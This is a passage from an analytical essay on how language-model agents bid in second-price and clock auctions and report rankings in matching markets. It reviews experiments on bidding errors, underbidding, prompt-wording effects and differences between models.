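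Prompt-dependence threatens the assumption that an agent has a single valuation to report. Suppose a hotel agent bids $300 when its prompt mentions the guest's anniversary and $180 when it mentions saving money, and the highest rival bid is $250. With the anniversary prompt, the agent wins and pays $250. If the room is worth $300 to the guest, the guest gains $50, but if it is worth only $180, the guest loses $70. Each bid is truthful under its own prompt, and nothing in the auction shows which one reflects what the guest wants.

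For delegated preferences, the standard is the guest's own value, so a prompt that produces a different figure causes a bidding error. This prompt-dependence gives the guest no new way to cheat, because choosing the agent's prompt amounts to choosing its bid, and in a VCG auction the guest does best with a prompt that produces their real value. For a model's own preferences, there may be no standard to compare a bid against, and it is then unclear what a truthful bid would be.

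Guo recommends *obviously strategy-proof* mechanisms, such as an ascending clock auction. In these mechanisms, whenever an agent has to decide, the worst result of acting truthfully is at least as good as the best result of deviating. They may help agents that reason badly about auctions, but the results still depend on the prompts. An agent deciding whether to stay in at $200 has to judge whether the room is worth more than $200, and its prompt can change that judgment too.

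### When the bids are wrong

Full bids contain more information than choices, but only if they are accurate. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested the accuracy of bids with 150 people. Each received a virtual object and was told its exact value, which was 60 units of experimental money for half of them and 30 for the other half. They then named selling prices under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, with real money at stake.

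Only 13% of those with the 60-unit object and 5% of those with the 30-unit object named a best price. The average prices, 73 and 54, were in the right order but too high, and they were 19 units apart instead of 30. Individual prices varied so much that, if they were normally distributed, a person with the 60-unit object would name a higher price than a person with the 30-unit object only about four times in five.

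These participants didn't have to work out what the object was worth, but a hotel agent does. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study people who don't know their own values and need effort to learn them, such as customers for a new product. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure may give them too little reason to find out. If they all make similar mistakes, even the average of many answers will be wrong. The paper proposes having participants first predict the average stated price, with a large reward for accuracy. Under favourable conditions, this recovers the average value in the population, but an auction needs each bidder's value.

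Shared mistakes do less harm to the choice of winner than to the price. Suppose two agents built on the same model represent guests who value a room at $300 and $280, and both overstate these values by 20%. They bid $360 and $336. The right guest wins, but pays the other guest's bid of $336 for a room they value at $300. If only the second agent overstates its guest's value, the wrong guest wins and pays $300 for a room they value at $280.

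The example with values from 0 to 1 shows roughly how accurate bids have to be. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. If the wrong agent wins in a share q of auctions, and this is equally likely whatever the gap between the values, the average value achieved is 2/3 − q/3. Bids do worse than the single posted price once q exceeds 2/9 (about 22%), and worse than the best auction with one question per agent once q exceeds 1/18 (about 6%). With real bidders, the wrong agent is probably more likely to win when the values are close, and those mistakes lose less value, so the error rate could be somewhat higher than these thresholds before bids do worse.

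Agents can also answer posted prices incorrectly. If each agent does so 10% of the time, the average value under the single posted price falls from 0.593 to 0.554. Full bids would then be better as long as the wrong agent won fewer than about 34% of auctions.

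## Auction and matching experiments with language-model agents

Whether an auctioneer should ask agents for bids or choices depends on how often the agents get each one wrong. Researchers have measured these errors by having language models bid against one another in auctions and apply for places in matching markets. Nearly all of these experiments assign the agents their values or rankings, so they test how well agents report their preferences but not whether agents can work them out for themselves.

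### Two ways to run the same auction

An *ascending clock* auction applies the second-price rule without sealed bids. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each step, every remaining agent chooses to stay or leave, and leaving is final. The last remaining agent wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. If three agents value a room at $40, $30 and $20 and all act truthfully, the first wins and pays about $30 in either format.

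Both formats are strategy-proof, but only the clock auction meets the stricter condition of obvious strategy-proofness, which the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. Under this condition, the worst result of acting truthfully is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

Suppose an agent values the room at $30 and the clock stands at $25. If it leaves now, it gains nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $30, it gains nothing at worst and may win the room for less than $30. Once the price passes $30, staying can't be better than leaving. The agent can see this without considering what its rivals will do.

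Now suppose the agent is choosing between a truthful sealed bid of $30 and a bid of $25. The worst result of bidding $30 is to gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $25 is to gain nearly $30 if rivals bid almost nothing. By this comparison, the truthful bid is not obviously better. To see that it is better, the agent has to compare the two bids against the same rival bid. The results differ only when the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, where only the $30 bid wins, at a profit.

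*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that an agent can find the truthful bid by comparing only neighbouring bids. Raising a whole-dollar bid from b to b + 1 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly b, in which case it changes the agent's gain by its value minus b. An agent with a value of $30 therefore does better by moving up from $25 or down from $35 until neither neighbouring bid is an improvement. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a sealed-bid auction is not much harder than a clock auction for an agent that reasons carefully.

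### Errors in sealed bids and under the clock

Zhu and colleagues ran both formats with four models from 2024 and early 2025. Each auction had three bidders, with values between $0 and $49. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders did not learn when others left. The table shows the average difference between an agent's bid or exit price and its value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
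| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helped GPT-4o and Gemma most and Gemini least. Some sealed bids missed the agent's value by $10 to $20, and errors that large mostly disappeared under the clock. The averages understate the errors because bids that are too high cancel out bids that are too low. Claude's sealed bids look nearly perfect in the table, but their average absolute error was about $2.

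The clock auction also reveals less than sealed bids do, because it stops when the second-to-last agent leaves and so never shows how much the winner would have paid. It also needs many more answers. An agent that stays until the price reaches $40 has answered 80 questions, and if it had a 1% chance of leaving by mistake each time, it would leave too early in 55% of auctions. The models evidently made fewer mistakes than that while the price was far below their value, since losing bidders left within $0.33 to $1.16 of their value on average, depending on the model.

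Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, found a similar advantage for the clock auction in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, last updated in September 2026. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the average truthful bid. Bidders can see when others leave in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

| Bidder | Sealed bid | Open clock | Closed clock |
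|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | – | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.4% | – | – |

The figures for people were reconstructed from the summary statistics of older experiments. The evidence for Claude and Gemini is limited, since each model has 46 usable clock bids in the cells shown and only two in each blank cell.

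GPT-5 mini has no clock results for a different reason. It stated the best strategy at the start and never went through the prices one by one, so the researchers had no bids to record. Software could take the limit such a model states and stay in the auction for it until the price reaches that limit, but the agent would then have submitted a sealed bid.

### Why the models bid too low

People tend to bid too high in second-price auctions. In the human experiment that Shah and colleagues used as a benchmark, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. Most of the models that made errors bid too low.

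Zhu and colleagues had each model write a short plan before it bid. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, so bidding $30 for a $30 item can't earn a profit. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the standard prediction is that each bids two-thirds of its value. In a second-price auction, a lower bid can lose the auction but can't reduce what the agent pays if it wins.

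GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, and its average bid was 82% to 88% of its value under each payment rule. In a third-price auction with three bidders, the standard prediction is a bid of twice the value.

When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so the errors came mainly from choosing the wrong plan rather than from difficulty assigning a value. Models had a different problem with hotel rooms, giving inconsistent prices when they had to work out for themselves what a room was worth.

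The models also erred in different ways. Gemini usually tried to keep a margin. Gemma tried to avoid overpaying, and three-quarters of its plans did not tie the bid to its value. Across the four models, bids based on such plans were $4.84 too low on average. Claude's average bid was slightly too low in this study, but about two-thirds of its wrong bids were too high when Shah and colleagues tested it with the same number of bidders and range of values.

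### Caution as a possible cause

In the standard auction, 86% of Gemma's plans described its approach as cautious or conservative, and it bid furthest below its value. Training that makes models careful might therefore also make them bid too low, but very little direct evidence supports this.

The closest test used instructions instead of training. Zhu and colleagues told models to behave like someone who would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing. The average absolute error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and it rose in all four models. Risk aversion doesn't justify these lower bids, because a truthful bid in this auction can never lose money. Telling models to enjoy risk made Claude bid an average of $8.40 above its value but affected the other models less.

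These results show that an instruction to be cautious can lower bids. Safety training may do the same, but that is a guess, because the researchers did not compare a model before and after such training. It's also possible that Gemma's cautious language is not the reason for its low bids. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests that training models to be agreeable could make them give in too early in negotiations, but it does not test this.

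### Explaining the rule without changing the format

Zhu and colleagues also reduced errors without the clock, by keeping the sealed bid and changing only the text that came with it. The table shows the average absolute error in dollars.

| Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Describe what happens if you win and if you lose, and make the same point | 3.20 | 1.29 |
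| Restate the rule as a menu | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Ask for the worst case of each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Ask what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |

The first two changes helped all four models. Both improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they narrowly miss the 5% threshold after correction for all twenty changes tested. Requiring models to consider the worst case made them write about it far more often but did not noticeably improve their bids. Asking them to think about rivals made their bids worse.

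The menu version accurately described the highest rival bid as each agent's "price to win", which might be expected to make the case for truthful bidding clearer. Agents still had to bid before they knew this price, so the result doesn't show that models are bad at choosing from menus with known prices. Shah and colleagues note that a menu description had no reliable effect on people's bids either.

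They also tried describing the sealed bid as the price at which the agent would automatically leave a clock auction with a rising price. The average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 8.1% to 7.1% for Claude, but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini. Claude's improvement was mixed, since the share of its bids within 2% of its value fell from 28% to 7%.

GPT-4o thus got part of the clock's benefit without making any stay-or-leave choices. The real clock breaks the decision into small questions, shows the current price and makes the result of each answer easier to see. Zhu and colleagues can't tell which of these helped. They cite an earlier experiment with people in which seeing the clock and learning when others left both improved bidding, while bidding step by step added no significant benefit. If models are similar, the stay-or-leave choices may explain little of the improvement.

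The models' explanations would not have settled the question. Bids improved when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether an agent wins, not what it pays, but none of the 600 plans repeated this point.

### Rankings and yes-or-no questions

Matching markets allow a similar comparison without money. Zhu and colleagues had models act as four students applying to four schools with one place each. In one version, each student submitted a full ranking for deferred acceptance, the strategy-proof procedure in which schools provisionally hold applicants. The prompt listed the schools in the student's order of preference, so a model could report truthfully by copying the list. The prompt also identified the popular schools, and this may have led some models to adjust their rankings.

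In the other version, the student answered questions such as whether school Y was its favourite among those remaining. A student who said yes got the place immediately, while one who said no stayed in the process but could lose the place to another student before its next turn. This procedure is obviously strategy-proof, but only because every school ranked the same two students ahead of the other two. Such a procedure does not exist for every set of school priorities.

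| Model | School pairs in the wrong order, full rankings | Wrong answers, sequential questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 16 of 194 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |

The table does not show that the questions helped Gemini and harmed Claude, because its percentages measure different things. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, and swapping two adjacent schools puts one of the six in the wrong order. Claude's 5.8% could mean that about 35% of its rankings contained one such swap, or that about 6% were completely reversed. The 8.2% is a share of individual answers, and a student who gets its favourite school straight away may give only one.

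The sequential questions also collect less information. A student who says yes to the first question never reveals how it ranks the other three schools, so it cannot put them in the wrong order. If researchers rebuild rankings from the answers and count wrongly ordered pairs, they find no errors for any model, even though Claude gave 16 wrong answers, 13 of which were refusals of the student's favourite school.

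A short explanation also reduced errors here. When the prompt for full rankings said that a rejection only redirects a student to their next choice, the average share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking models to think one step ahead raised the share to 7.8%.

Newer models are more truthful when they report full rankings, but how truthful they are depends on the matching rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a profitable lie. A report counted as truthful only if the whole ranking matched the agent's true preferences.

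Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the agents' reports were truthful in the two sets of preferences that the researchers compared with a human experiment. In the human experiment, about 55% were truthful. The agents' rate was 99% to 100% under *random serial dictatorship*, in which applicants take turns in a random order and each gets the remaining place it ranked highest. The rate was lower under *top trading cycles*, in which applicants in effect trade the priorities they hold at different places. For Gemini, it was mostly between 70% and 90%.

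All three rules are strategy-proof and require a full ranking, so the differences can't come from the answer format. They probably come from how easy each rule is to understand, since top trading cycles is the most complicated of the three. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* shows that comparing neighbouring rankings is enough to find the truthful one under all three rules, but the models evidently didn't always find it.

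Some of the truthful reports may reflect the models' training data. Hoshino and colleagues found that models sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy when the prompt mentioned neither. Models were slightly less truthful when the market matched people to jobs than when it matched them to schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

### Two models in the same auction

Models can differ greatly even in a simple auction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports a sealed-bid experiment in which the agent with the highest value, 90, should have bid 90. Llama 4 Scout did so in 30 of 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 of 30, with winning bids ranging from 75 to 100.

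The agent with the highest value still won every time. The next-highest value was 65, so even a bid of 75 was enough to beat a truthful rival. Comparing only the winners would have shown no difference between the models. If rivals' values had been 80 or 85, some of the same bids could have lost.

In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, the researchers' software recorded the first number in each response as the bid. The models sometimes numbered the steps of their reasoning, so the software sometimes mistook a step number for the bid. This made the model look less truthful than it was, and the researchers corrected the error and ran the experiment again.

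Neither this study nor the one by Shah and colleagues put different models in the same auction, but real auctions may well do so. Suppose one guest's agent runs on Gemma and another's on Claude, and each makes its average error from the sealed-bid experiment. If the rooms are worth $32 to the first guest and $29 to the second, the agents bid $26.70 and $28.50, and the second guest wins despite the lower value. A guest can therefore lose because of which model the booking service uses.

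### What newer models leave for the clock to fix

Zhu and colleagues chose models that understood the tasks but still made mistakes. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with sealed bids. The average error was 3 cents, so explaining the rule could hardly reduce it.

The menu description still caused serious errors in two of these models. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 plans, most written under the menu description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, but the auction it was in was not first-price. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value. The average value was $24.50, so this formula alone would produce an average error of about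 $8.

Wording also affected behavior in the clock auction. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out at prices that differed from its value by an average of $0.49 under one description of how the values arose, and $2.12 under another. Even the smaller error, about one step of the clock, is larger than its error in the standard sealed auction.

The clock did not clearly help the weakest model either. Llama 3 8B produced at most eight usable bids in either clock format that Shah and colleagues tested, and these were further from its value than its sealed bids were. The evidence for stay-or-leave choices therefore comes mostly from models of intermediate ability, which could follow the procedure but misunderstood the sealed-bid rule. An auctioneer who expects such models, perhaps because they are cheap to run, has some reason to use a clock. With the newer models, a plain description of the second-price rule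 works at least as well and needs one answer instead of dozens.

This conclusion applies to agents that already know what the item is worth. Shah and colleagues also ran auctions in which the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its worth. The bidder with the highest estimate has usually overestimated, so a winner who ignores this tends to pay too much. GPT-5 mini was almost perfect when it knew its value but made substantial errors here, with an average deviation of 15% under the second-price rule and 30% under the first-price rule. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for known values because the benchmarks differ.

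A hotel agent also has to estimate a value, using what a guest has said. None of these experiments compared a sealed bid with a clock auction for such an agent. A clock auction would let the agent judge one price at a time, but it would also show the agent dozens of prices before it had settled on a value, and any of them could influence its answer.
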